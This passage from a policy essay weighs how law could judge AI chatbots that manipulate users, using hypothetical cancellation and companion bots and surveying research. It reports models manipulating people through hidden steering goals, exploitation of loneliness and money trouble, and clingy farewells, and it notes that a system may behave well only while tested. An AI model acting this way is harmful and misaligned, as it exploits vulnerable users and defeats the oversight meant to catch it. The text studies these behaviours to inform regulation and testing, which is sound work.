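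The detectors could still recognise exploitation about as well as before. An auditor may therefore be fairly sure that a reply exploits a customer's money trouble but have almost no idea whether the operator asked for it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could make operators register their commercial goals, so that auditors could look them up instead of inferring them.

### A goal the system has learned

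A learned goal is the hardest kind of aim to identify. Carroll and colleagues define a system as intending a behaviour if we can understand the system as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. They want to separate manipulation that happens by chance from manipulation that systematically serves an outcome. They make no claim about whether the system has a mind, and they admit that researchers don't agree on how to measure intent in this sense.

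*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a more exact definition, in which you do something in order to get a result if you would have had no reason to do it had the result been guaranteed. Someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway.

In symbols, let *π* be the system's policy, meaning its way of choosing what to do, and let *π′* be an alternative it could have followed. *U* is its utility, or how well it does by its own standard, and *E* is the average over everything that might happen. The system intends to cause the outcomes *Y* in the circumstances *W* if, for some *π′*:

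*E*[*U* | *π*] ≤ *E*[*U* | *π′*, with *Y* fixed in *W* as it would be under *π*]

*Y* and *W* must also be minimal, so that the inequality fails if we remove anything from either. This keeps irrelevant side effects out.

Suppose the cancellation chatbot gets 1 point for each renewal and ten customers write to it. Whatever it says, four will renew and four will cancel. The other two will renew only if it brings up their loneliness.

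| Policy | Renewals | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bring up loneliness (*π*) | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |
| Explain the options (*π′*) | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Explain the options, with the two undecided customers certain to renew | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |

If those two renewals were certain, explaining the options would do just as well, so the chatbot intended to cause them. It didn't intend to cause the other four, because those customers would have renewed anyway.

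The definition also separates means from side effects. If the remark works by making the two customers sad, guaranteeing their sadness would also bring the plain explanation up to 0.6, and the chatbot intended the sadness as a means. But if they renewed because the same message offered a discount, guaranteeing their sadness would leave the plain explanation at 0.4, and the sadness would be a side effect even if the chatbot could predict it. This definition of intent is narrower than the US Supreme Court's in *Gypsum*, where knowing that the effects would probably follow was enough.

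Testers usually can't observe a system's utility or its beliefs, so Ward and colleagues add a version that depends only on behaviour. If *Γ*(*M*) is what the system does in situation *M*, the test is whether

*Γ*(*M*) ≠ *Γ*(*M* with *Y* fixed in *W*)

Testers guarantee the outcome and see whether the system behaves differently. The two versions agree if the system finds the best policy in every altered situation and departs from the alternative only when it benefits. Real chatbots meet these conditions only roughly.

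The test can reveal that a system learned something other than what its developers rewarded. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. It had learned to reach the end, although it was rewarded for collecting the coin. A program trained with coins in varied places went for the coin.

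Ward and colleagues tried the same approach on GPT-4. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and it dropped hints about yellow fruit until the user said the word. If the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. This fits the definition, but the test went wrong on another example. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues think it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Another possibility is that the word shifted it from being helpful to being cautious.

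The cancellation chatbot raises a similar difficulty. If a tester writes "I've already renewed", almost any chatbot will stop talking about renewal, including one that brought up loneliness out of habit. A better test would keep the topic but leave the chatbot no renewal to secure. The tester could write that they have renewed for a year and can't cancel, but still wonder whether the service is worth it. If the chatbot mentions loneliness when the user can still cancel but not in this case, that is decent evidence that the remark was aimed at getting the user to renew.

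Asking the chatbot for its reasons is less reliable, as Lee and Park found with pricing models. Passing a test may not prove much either, because a system may behave well only while it is being tested.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed a way to interpret the phrase "purposefully manipulative", which was already in the draft Act. They would look for a reward that favours the influence, behaviour that systematically pursues an outcome, and people who are largely unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On this reading, a system can be purposefully manipulative even if no human planned the manipulation. But the third element would exclude manipulation that people notice, even though Franklin and colleagues concede that guilt trips can still work in that case.

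### Does manipulation need intent at all?

Many philosophers would say that a chatbot can't manipulate anyone unless somebody means it to. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. "Targeting" suggests a purpose, and Carroll and colleagues quote a version of this account that explicitly requires intention. They contrast it with Marcia Baron's view that manipulators need not realise they intend to manipulate, as long as they pursue some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it.

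Klenk drops the requirement that manipulation be intentional. On this view, influence is manipulative if it serves a goal and the choice of method isn't explained by an effort to show the other person reasons. Klenk first called this carelessness, in *(Online) manipulation* (2021), but now prefers "indifference", because a manipulator may plan very carefully. Accidental influence still doesn't count, because the influence must have a function. A cancellation page with too many steps, for example, has the function of keeping subscribers, whether or not any designer thought of it that way. Klenk's own example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which selects videos to keep people watching, regardless of whether a video gives them a good reason to watch it.

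Suppose the cancellation chatbot has no plan. Training has merely linked phrases like "I live alone" to remarks about empty evenings, and the chatbot makes those remarks even to customers who have already renewed. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, expects people who feel cut off from society to turn to chatbots, and warns that trusting chatbots makes people easier to exploit. In Jiang and colleagues' study, when models exploited a customer's having nobody to talk to, they most often offered themselves as someone to rely on.

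The accounts disagree about this chatbot:

- If manipulation requires someone to intend it, there is none here, although the lonely customer reads the same words as before.
- Ward and colleagues' test finds no intention to cause renewals, because the remarks continue when renewal is certain.
- On Baron's view, the company may be the manipulator. It was trying to keep customers, and it was reckless if it ignored how the chatbot did so.
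- On Klenk's view, the influence is manipulative. Training kept the remarks because they led to renewals, and giving customers reasons had nothing to do with it.

Klenk's answer seems the most natural from the customer's side, but it covers too much. The same training may have taught the chatbot to point out that a customer used the app on 25 days last month. That is a good reason to stay, but the chatbot learned to give it only because it worked, so Klenk's answer would cover it too. Klenk accepts a similar result for a politician who uses sound arguments just because they win votes. That is a fair criticism of the politician, but it would be a strange basis for fining a company whose chatbot told the truth.

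Klenk recognises the danger of classing too many AI systems as manipulative, and suggests comparing the method a system used with the one it would have used to reveal reasons. This could work quite well as a test, since a regulator could run a second copy of the chatbot with instructions only to help customers decide. That copy would probably mention the 25 days too, but not the empty evenings. Strictly, the test changes Klenk's account, because it judges the reply rather than why the system selected it, but that seems like an improvement for a law.

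### Counting attempts

That comparison needs only the chatbot's replies. Several recent studies also use replies alone to measure propensity, which is how often a model attempts something under given conditions.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures attempts to persuade, whether or not they succeed. It defines an attempt as any content with the "apparent goal" of shaping someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. In its test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, the researchers tell a model to persuade a simulated user of a given statement, and another model judges whether each message is an attempt. The 600 statements range from harmless facts to calls for torture and mass murder.

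GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics. When the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts, it refused every time. A company that tested only direct requests for help would have missed the attempts at persuasion.

The automatic judge was reasonably reliable, agreeing with the majority of three human raters on 84% of a sample of messages and on 77% of those about the most harmful topics. The researchers had left outright refusals out of the sample because they were too easy to judge. When five different models judged the same conversations, they put GPT-4o's attempt rate on the most harmful topics between 56% and 65%. With a different model playing the user, the range was 57% to 74%. The judge was much worse at grading how strongly a message tried to persuade. Whether a system exceeded a legal threshold of, say, 60% could therefore depend on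 which model judged it, and a rule based on degrees of pressure would be even less reliable.

The test has two weaknesses as a measure of unplanned manipulation. Because the researchers told the models to persuade, it measures their willingness to carry out someone else's aim. It also counts attempts to persuade that are not manipulative, such as a patient explanation of the facts.

Jiang and colleagues' study is closer to what a manipulation rule would need. They looked for sentences that used a customer's situation as a reason or as pressure, and paired each customer with a near-identical one. One wrote that money was extremely tight, for example, and the other that money was not an issue. They then calculated:

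targeting = (exploitation with a goal − without a goal, vulnerable customer) − (the same difference, matched customer)

Targeting measures how much more a sales goal raises exploitation of customers in difficulty than of other customers. It distinguishes a chatbot that presses everyone equally from one that presses harder on people in difficulty. For example, if a sales goal raises exploitation from 5% to 25% of replies for customers short of money, and from 5% to 15% for the others, targeting is 20 − 10, or 10 percentage points. For the open models, targeting was 10.4 points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress.

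But a model's record on one task may not carry over to another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In the sales setting, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions about a product, and the researchers counted false and misleading answers. In bargaining, they counted how often a model exaggerated what it needed.

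The models' manipulation rankings in five of the settings had an average correlation of 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order each time and 0 would mean no relationship. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. With only six models, any single comparison is noisy, but if models had a stable tendency to manipulate, the average should have been well above zero.

The causes differed too. In sales, models misled buyers mainly when the product was bad and honest answers would have lost the sale. Instructions about honesty mattered much less. In bargaining, the penalty for lying mattered most. So the subscription company could not rely much on a developer's certificate that a model rarely manipulates. It would have to test its own chatbot, with its own instructions, on people who want to cancel.

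### Attempts and objective aims

Zaman and colleagues treat manipulation as a property of what a model produces and make no claims about its intentions. In competition law, courts similarly infer an agreement's objective aim from its content and context, and the Irish beef processors' good motives didn't change what their plan was aimed at. A regulator could likewise examine what a chatbot writes, to whom and in what situation, without deciding whether the model has anything like intentions.

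The pattern of attempts matches objective aims best of the five meanings, and a regulator can study it with the least help from the company. The reward could still serve as context, as the companies' incentives did in *Teva*. For example, if a chatbot plays on loneliness mainly with people who live alone, an innocent explanation is less likely if its developer rewarded renewals.

The analogy is weaker in other ways. An agreement has fixed terms, and a court can read them all. A chatbot's replies vary, so a regulator has to sample them and decide how many manipulative ones make a pattern. The beef processors also chose their terms, whereas nobody chose the chatbot's words. A pattern of attempts may show what the system is directed at, but a regulator still needs a legal basis for holding the developer or operator responsible.

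The content of a remark can also be ambiguous. A chatbot that mentions a customer's loneliness may be comforting them or pressing them to stay. Jiang and colleagues' detectors missed more exploitation when customers were vulnerable, possibly because sympathy and pressure use many of the same words. The regulator would have to look at how the chatbot uses the remark in the conversation. "That sounds hard, and here is how to cancel" expresses sympathy and helps the customer leave, while "that sounds hard, so why give up the company you have here?" uses their loneliness to discourage them from cancelling.

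The largest difference is in what a court can conclude from the aim. Courts have long experience of what price-fixing does, but there is no comparable record for chatbots that play on loneliness. Even a clear pattern of attempts to manipulate customers doesn't show how many would have cancelled if the chatbot had just given them the facts.

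## Measuring what an AI system does to people's decisions

To find that out, someone has to compare customers who read the remarks about loneliness with similar customers who didn't. Such comparisons measure efficacy, which is how much contact with a model changes what people believe or do. Several research groups have run them, and the results depend heavily on what they compared.

### A biased adviser and a set of cards

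Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in total, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Each experiment went roughly like this:

1. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance version, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one.
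2. The researchers randomly split them into three groups. Two groups chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In the "explicit steering" group, it also had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. In the "non-explicit" group, it had only the goal, and instructions not to deceive anyone. The third group read one-sided arguments on cards, without any AI.
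3. Participants gave their view again. They then had the chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

The researchers counted a view as strengthened if it moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, and as switched if it crossed the middle to the side the AI or the cards favoured. They reported the results as odds ratios. In finance, 316 of the 644 people in the explicit group strengthened their view and 328 didn't. In the card group, 99 did and 489 didn't. The odds ratio is (316/328) ÷ (99/489), or 4.76. The shares of people who strengthened their view were 49% and 17%, so the explicit group's share was about three times as large, even though the odds ratio is nearly five.

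In the table, the first number in each cell is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering. A value of 1 means the AI did no better than the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strengthened their view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
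| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The effects on beliefs were mostly larger than those on actions. In health, neither action changed by more than chance could explain, and in public policy, donations did not either.

In the explicit group, 59% of people strengthened their view in health, compared with 49% in finance. The odds ratio for health is close to 1 because the health cards on their own strengthened the views of 58% of the people who read them. The odds ratios therefore don't show that Gemini was harmless on health and dangerous on finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the health cards unusually convincing because they contained reviews from supposed focus groups. They also suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have made its conversations duller.

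Indian participants differed from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to commit to action on health and public policy, but fewer of them strengthened their views. Americans and Britons differed in only five of 12 comparisons. In public policy, for example, Americans were more likely to strengthen their views and to donate. These tests combine the AI groups with the card group, so they measure how responses to the whole exercise differed by country, not whether the AI was more effective in one country than in another.

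### More manipulation, same result

An automatic judge checked Gemini's replies on public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% of replies without it. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four measures of what people believed or did.

People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the AI's position, while attacks on an out-group and doubts about sources such as the media were associated with more belief change. Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't prove that frightening people backfires.

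Measurement error could also explain part of the mismatch. The automatic judge was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. If it often miscounts the cues, any real link between cues and outcomes will look weaker than it is.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch using different tools. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as investing or feeling lonely. The model had a hidden harmful aim in some conversations, a hidden helpful aim in others, and no hidden aim in the rest. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Language models asked to predict the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but some consistently overestimated it and others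 consistently underestimated it.

The contrary evidence is weaker. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026), stronger manipulative framing had stronger effects on 120 people, and some effects remained a week later. But the researchers recruited through academic mailing lists and online communities, and their main measure combines compliance with trust and emotional reaction. They also report the correlation between manipulation and that measure as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another.

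A regulator can't tell how effective an AI system's manipulation is by counting its attempts. This matters a great deal for a rule about effects, but it may not matter much for a rule about aims, since a failed attempt is still an attempt.

### Persuaded or manipulated?

Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts everyone who changed their mind, including people convinced by a good argument. Without explicit steering, more than 90% of Gemini's replies on public policy contained none of the eight cues, yet people still switched sides far more often than with the cards. Much of that effect may have been ordinary persuasion. In finance, talking through the options may simply have helped people understand them.

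The comparison between the two AI groups is better evidence about manipulation itself. Explicit steering produced significantly more change in three of the 12 comparisons: strengthened views in finance, and both measures of belief in health. The largest gap was in health, where 55% of the explicit group switched sides, compared with 41% of the non-explicit group. Instructions to manipulate therefore increased the effect in some settings, though by far less than the headline figure of 4.76 suggests.

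Another approach is to look for choices that nobody has a good reason to make. A press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026) describes an experiment by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg on "dominated" investments, which are worse than an available alternative in at least one respect and better in none. Biased AI advice put some people off the best option, though they would have chosen well without it. If a customer picks a dominated option after talking to a chatbot, they probably didn't have a good reason. Few real decisions are that clear, and the decision to keep a subscription usually isn't one of them.

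In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating manipulation by comparing manipulative AI advisers with a neutral one. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three advisers. The neutral adviser tried only to help, the second had a hidden objective of pushing a worse option, and the third had the same kind of objective plus a set of established psychological tactics. The researchers then checked whether people rated the pushed option above the best one.

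| Decision | Hidden objective only | Hidden objective plus tactics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial, such as a purchase | 5.24 | 7.96 |
| Emotional, such as handling a conflict | 5.52 | 5.71 |

These odds ratios, measured against the neutral adviser, are large, but the decisions were hypothetical and the sample was small. The researchers found no clear evidence that the tactics helped overall, so a system with a bad objective may be able to mislead people without much psychological skill.

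### Long goodbyes

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied both attempts at manipulation and their effects. They first tested six companion apps already on the market, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and said goodbye. The researchers then read the replies.

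Five of the apps used emotional manipulation in an average of 37.4% of their replies, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies were complaints that the user was leaving too soon, and some described the chatbot physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a well-being app called Flourish, never used emotional manipulation. The audit can't show whether anyone at the five companies planned the behaviour.

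In an experiment to measure the effect, 1,161 people chatted with the researchers' own chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. People who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those who got "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

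People stayed because the promise of one more thing made them curious, or because the pushier messages made some of them angry enough to argue, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of people who replied to the manipulative farewells, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

This is good evidence that a single message can change behaviour against someone's stated wish, though the change was less than a minute and a half and nobody suffered significant harm. A follow-up with 1,160 people found the same effect after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so the tactic doesn't depend on a long relationship. It is unclear what happens when an app uses the tactic on the same lonely person every night.

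### Compared with what?

All these studies compare an AI system with something else. Competition lawyers call this comparison a counterfactual and often struggle to construct one. A researcher with a chatbot can choose the comparison, and that choice can determine the result.

Suppose 360 of every 1,000 customers who talk to the cancellation chatbot keep their subscription. The company also tries four alternatives, with these invented results:

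| What customers get instead | How many of 1,000 stay | Apparent effect of the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cancel button and no AI | 200 | +160 |
| A page of one-sided arguments | 320 | +40 |
| The same chatbot, told only to help people decide | 290 | +70 |
| The chatbot's previous version | 350 | +10 |

Comparing the chatbot with a cancel button gives the largest effect, but that figure includes people who gave up on cancelling because chatting was tedious. It measures the effect of the whole cancellation process, which may be what a consumer body cares about.

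Akbulut and colleagues used a baseline like the static page. Comparing a chatbot with such a page shows what conversation adds to one-sided text. But if the page is manipulative too, the chatbot will look less manipulative than it is, as the health cards illustrate.

The helpful chatbot seems the best baseline for the AI Act's ban, because the ban concerns the effect of a technique. The two chatbots are equally fluent and know the service equally well, so most of the difference in their effects comes from how they treat the customer. This baseline is also imperfect, because a model may have learned manipulative habits that survive an instruction to be helpful. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini only to help simulated users decide, the judge still found a manipulative cue in 1.9% of replies.

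Comparing a model with its previous version takes little effort and would catch a sudden change like the flattering GPT-4o update, but it is poor at catching gradual changes. If each of ten updates leads another ten customers in 1,000 to stay, no single comparison looks alarming, but 100 more stay with the tenth version than with the original.

Researchers can also compare AI with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants talked to either an AI or a human without being told which. This comparison helps show whether AI adds a new danger, but it is less useful for deciding whether a company broke the law, because conduct no worse than a manipulative salesperson's can still be unacceptable.

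Another baseline, suited to influence that nobody requested, is the original text, which makes the model's own contribution easy to see. In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The researchers attribute this to a positive framing that the models added.

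### One conversation or eight weeks

Most of these experiments involve one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. A real assistant might have months to influence its user, which could make its effect much larger, although the best test so far suggests otherwise, at least for politics.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and had people use it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups for another eight weeks. For the first group, they instructed the chatbot to argue subtly against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about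 universal basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a vote on the proposal, the open conversation would have shifted 21 percentage points of the vote and covert persuasion about 1 point, which they couldn't reliably distinguish from zero.

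The main reason seems to be that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers added an economics news story and some suggested topics to encourage such conversations, but the share reached only 60%. If the whole effect came from those people, it would be about 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations each, which is still small.

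Part of the contrast may also come from timing, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. In a separate test of focused conversation, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that quietly favoured it. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, but three weeks later the shift had shrunk to 0.101.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. That argument is convincing for political views but much less reassuring for the cancellation chatbot, since every customer who reaches it has already raised the subject of cancelling. A companion app gets a chance to persuade users whenever they say goodbye, which happened in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in the three datasets that De Freitas and colleagues examined.

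### Averages can hide the people most at risk

The average effect can be tiny even when a few people are badly affected. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues with simulated users, a chatbot learned to harm the 2% of users who rewarded it and behaved well with everyone else.

Suppose 30% of customers would keep their subscription after talking to a helpful chatbot. The manipulative version raises that to 60% among very lonely customers, who make up 2% of the total, and has no effect on the rest. The average rises by only 0.6 percentage points. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people a trial needs in each group:

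*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the share of people who stay, averaged across the two groups, and *d* is the difference the trial should detect. The formula assumes an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial on all customers would need about 94,000 people in each group, while a trial on very lonely customers would need about 44 in each.

Testing vulnerable people separately is therefore far more efficient, if the tester knows which vulnerability matters. Jiang and colleagues' results on distress and money trouble suggest that it may not be loneliness. But their study measured only what the models wrote, and they note that it would take human studies to learn whether customers follow the advice.

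Recruiting vulnerable people to be manipulated also raises an obvious ethical problem.

### What people say and what they do

Beliefs are easier to measure than actions, but a change in beliefs may not predict a change in actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised signatures on real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but that the effects on signing were uncorrelated with the effects on attitudes. Prompts that made the AI give information changed attitudes more than other prompts did, but did not raise signatures any more than the others.

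A trial that only measures whether customers value the service more could miss a chatbot that gets them to renew without changing their opinion. The AI Act's ban on manipulation refers to a decision, so whether customers renew is the better measure.

Stated intentions are unreliable in another way. When De Freitas and colleagues described the farewell messages to 1,137 people, participants recognised all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The clingy and coercive messages made participants significantly more likely to say they would abandon the app, criticise it to others or want the company sued, but the promise of "one more thing", which had kept people longest, did not. A company that monitors complaints might therefore remove the clingy and coercive messages and keep the most effective tactic.

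### Harm that no trial may cause

The AI Act's condition of significant harm is the hardest one to test. Akbulut and colleagues say that researchers can't justify causing real harm to participants, so their study used fictitious funds and food supplements, and participants had only a small bonus at stake. An experiment can show that a chatbot gets people to put more money in a risky fund, but testing whether it costs them their savings would be unethical.

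A regulator would have to fill that gap by inference, for example by combining a trial on small purchases with separate evidence about what happens to people who overspend. The inference is weakest for slow psychological harm, because a small effect in one session is poor evidence of the effect of a year of sessions.

Once a product is in use, the company could estimate a suspected technique's effect by randomly giving some customers a version without it. It would then compare their renewals, refund requests and complaints with those of other customers over the following months. Removing a technique for some people is easier to justify than exposing new people to it. But if the company already has good evidence of serious harm, it should remove the technique for everyone, even though that ends the experiment. A regulator would need access to the company's systems, or at least to its results,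 to use this method.

Incident reports can cover harms that trials can't, such as suicides, ruined finances and broken relationships. They are poor evidence of how often a system does harm, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or what would have happened without the chatbot. The reports are more useful for deciding what to test next. If several families describe a companion app discouraging users from seeing friends, a tester can check how often it does so and whether a corrected version changes what users do.

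### What developers have agreed to test

Safety rules for the most advanced models have a different focus from Article 5. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most advanced models should always assess. It mainly concerns capability, meaning what a model could do if someone used it to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Developers should also consider a model's propensities, and they have considerable choice over methods. Akbulut and colleagues read the Code's definition of manipulation as resting mainly on harmful outcomes.

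Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that can reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The threshold is for capability, but the company tests it by measuring effects on people. It tested Gemini 3 Pro with an earlier version of the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, and added the figures on propensity only in the 2026 paper.

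Other developers handle manipulation differently, and they revise their frameworks often. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework, and left it to usage policies and its written rules for models. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy, which measure propensity. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for manipulation, although in 2024 the company had published a test of effect, an experiment that measured how far its models' arguments changed people's views.

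A model could pass all these tests and still be used in a chatbot that breaches Article 5, because the thresholds concern severe, large-scale harm and developers test the model before they know how each customer will use it. So the subscription company would still have to compare its chatbot with a version that just helps people decide.

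## Four possible rules, tested on one case

Even a well-designed comparison can miss harm to a small group of users. How the law treats such harm depends heavily on the type of rule, as the example of a hypothetical companion app shows.

The company trained its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings from the app's million users, hoping to make it a warm and supportive companion. About 2% of those users, or 20,000 people, are very lonely. When one of them mentions an evening out, the chatbot often replies that their friends have let them down before and that it will always be there. Nobody at the company wrote or wanted those replies, but training made them more common because lonely users gave them a thumbs up.

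This training raises the share of the lonely users who cancel plans with friends in a given month from 10% to 16%. That is 1,200 more people, but the average across all users rises by only 0.12 percentage points because nothing changes for the other 980,000.

Suppose the company compares the two versions on 2,000 users each. If 10% of its other users also cancel plans in a month, it should expect about 200 cancellations in one group and 202 in the other, and chance alone often produces a gap of 20. To detect the difference reliably, it would need about a million people in each group, twice as many users as it has. A trial on lonely users alone would need only about 500 in each group.

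| Rule | Where it applies | What an authority has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim only | Texas's AI act | Someone intended a prohibited result |
| Effect only | EU and US consumer law | An unfair practice is likely to affect consumers' decisions |
| Either | The AI Act and the Digital Services Act | An aim or an effect of distorting decisions |
| In stages | EU competition law, extended here to AI | A listed technique, or the effects of any other technique |

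### Aim only: Texas

Since 1 January 2026, the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) has prohibited anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime. The ban is part of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA.

The original Texas bill, Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709*, copied the ban in the EU's AI Act almost word for word, including the phrase "the objective or the effect". The next bill replaced that wording with a ban on AI systems that intentionally use deceptive trade practices. The final act contains neither provision.

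The act doesn't cover the companion app, because staying at home isn't self-harm, violence or a crime. Even if Texas added "cutting people off from their friends" to the list, the company wouldn't be liable, because it never aimed at that. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, point out that the intent requirement protects companies that break the rules inadvertently. They advise companies to keep a record of what each system is for. The companion company could honestly record that its app is meant to be a supportive friend.

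Competition law allows an authority to order a company to stop a behaviour without proving fault. Supporters of an intent test can argue that people deserve punishment only for harm they chose, but an order to stop is not a punishment, even though retraining a chatbot to comply may cost more than a fine. That possible cost is a reason to keep the order narrow.

Another argument for an intent requirement is that without one, people will avoid useful conduct for fear of breaking the law. The US Supreme Court relied on this argument in *Gypsum* and again in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats. In *Counterman*, it held that prosecutors must show that the speaker had some understanding of how threatening the messages were, because people who are unsure which speech is illegal may otherwise avoid lawful speech too.

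Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that this reasoning doesn't carry over to AI. A test of what someone really had in mind protects human liberty, but a program has no liberty to protect and can't be scared into silence. They want the law to use objective standards, which it can do in two ways:

- It can ascribe an intention, by presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does.
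- It can set a standard of conduct, usually reasonable care, for the people who design, train and run the program.

They add that, in general, nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human agent with an AI. This is persuasive for the companion app. If the company paid people to chat with lonely customers, and those workers spoke badly of a customer's friends to keep the customer talking, the company couldn't easily excuse itself by saying it had only rewarded the workers for customer satisfaction.

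The best objection is that developers can be scared even if programs can't. A nervous company might stop its chatbot from discussing friendship at all. Ayres and Balkin consider the people who would lose access to information, and answer that listeners' interests don't excuse a speaker who defames someone with malice. That answer covers speech that is already unlawful, but not the harmless speech that a cautious developer might filter out along with it.

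Reasonable care is a better standard because it doesn't require a company to prevent every bad reply. For defamation, Ayres and Balkin would expect developers to choose training data carefully, filter harmful output, test thoroughly and respond to new problems. A warning to users wouldn't be enough. They would also divide these duties between the company that builds a model, the one that fine-tunes it and the one that offers it to the public. In the companion case, most of the responsibility would fall on whoever trained the chatbot on approval.

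### The reward for not looking

An intent test also works only if an authority can find out what a company intended. Krook discusses several ways to establish intent for a chatbot, including "indirect intent". In an example from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, a hunter shoots at a deer, knowing that the shot is also likely to hit King William II. The hunter isn't aiming at the king, but indirectly intends his death.

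On this view, the companion company intended the cancelled evenings if it knew they were likely. That gives the company a reason not to run the trial on lonely users. It stays innocent unless it sees the rise from 10% to 16%, which would put it in the same position as the hunter.

Texas has a partial solution. Under its act, a company isn't liable if it discovers a violation through its own testing or through feedback from others. This encourages companies to look for violations, although the act doesn't expressly require them to fix the problem to use this defence. The defence is also slightly strange for a rule about intent, because a company should normally know what it intended without testing.

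Treating foreseeable consequences as intended would remove most of a company's incentive not to look for them, because ignorance wouldn't help a company that should have known. But "intention" would then mean little more than carelessness. Krook describes similar reasoning in a draft of the AI Act as circular, because it treats an outcome as intended if it was foreseeable.

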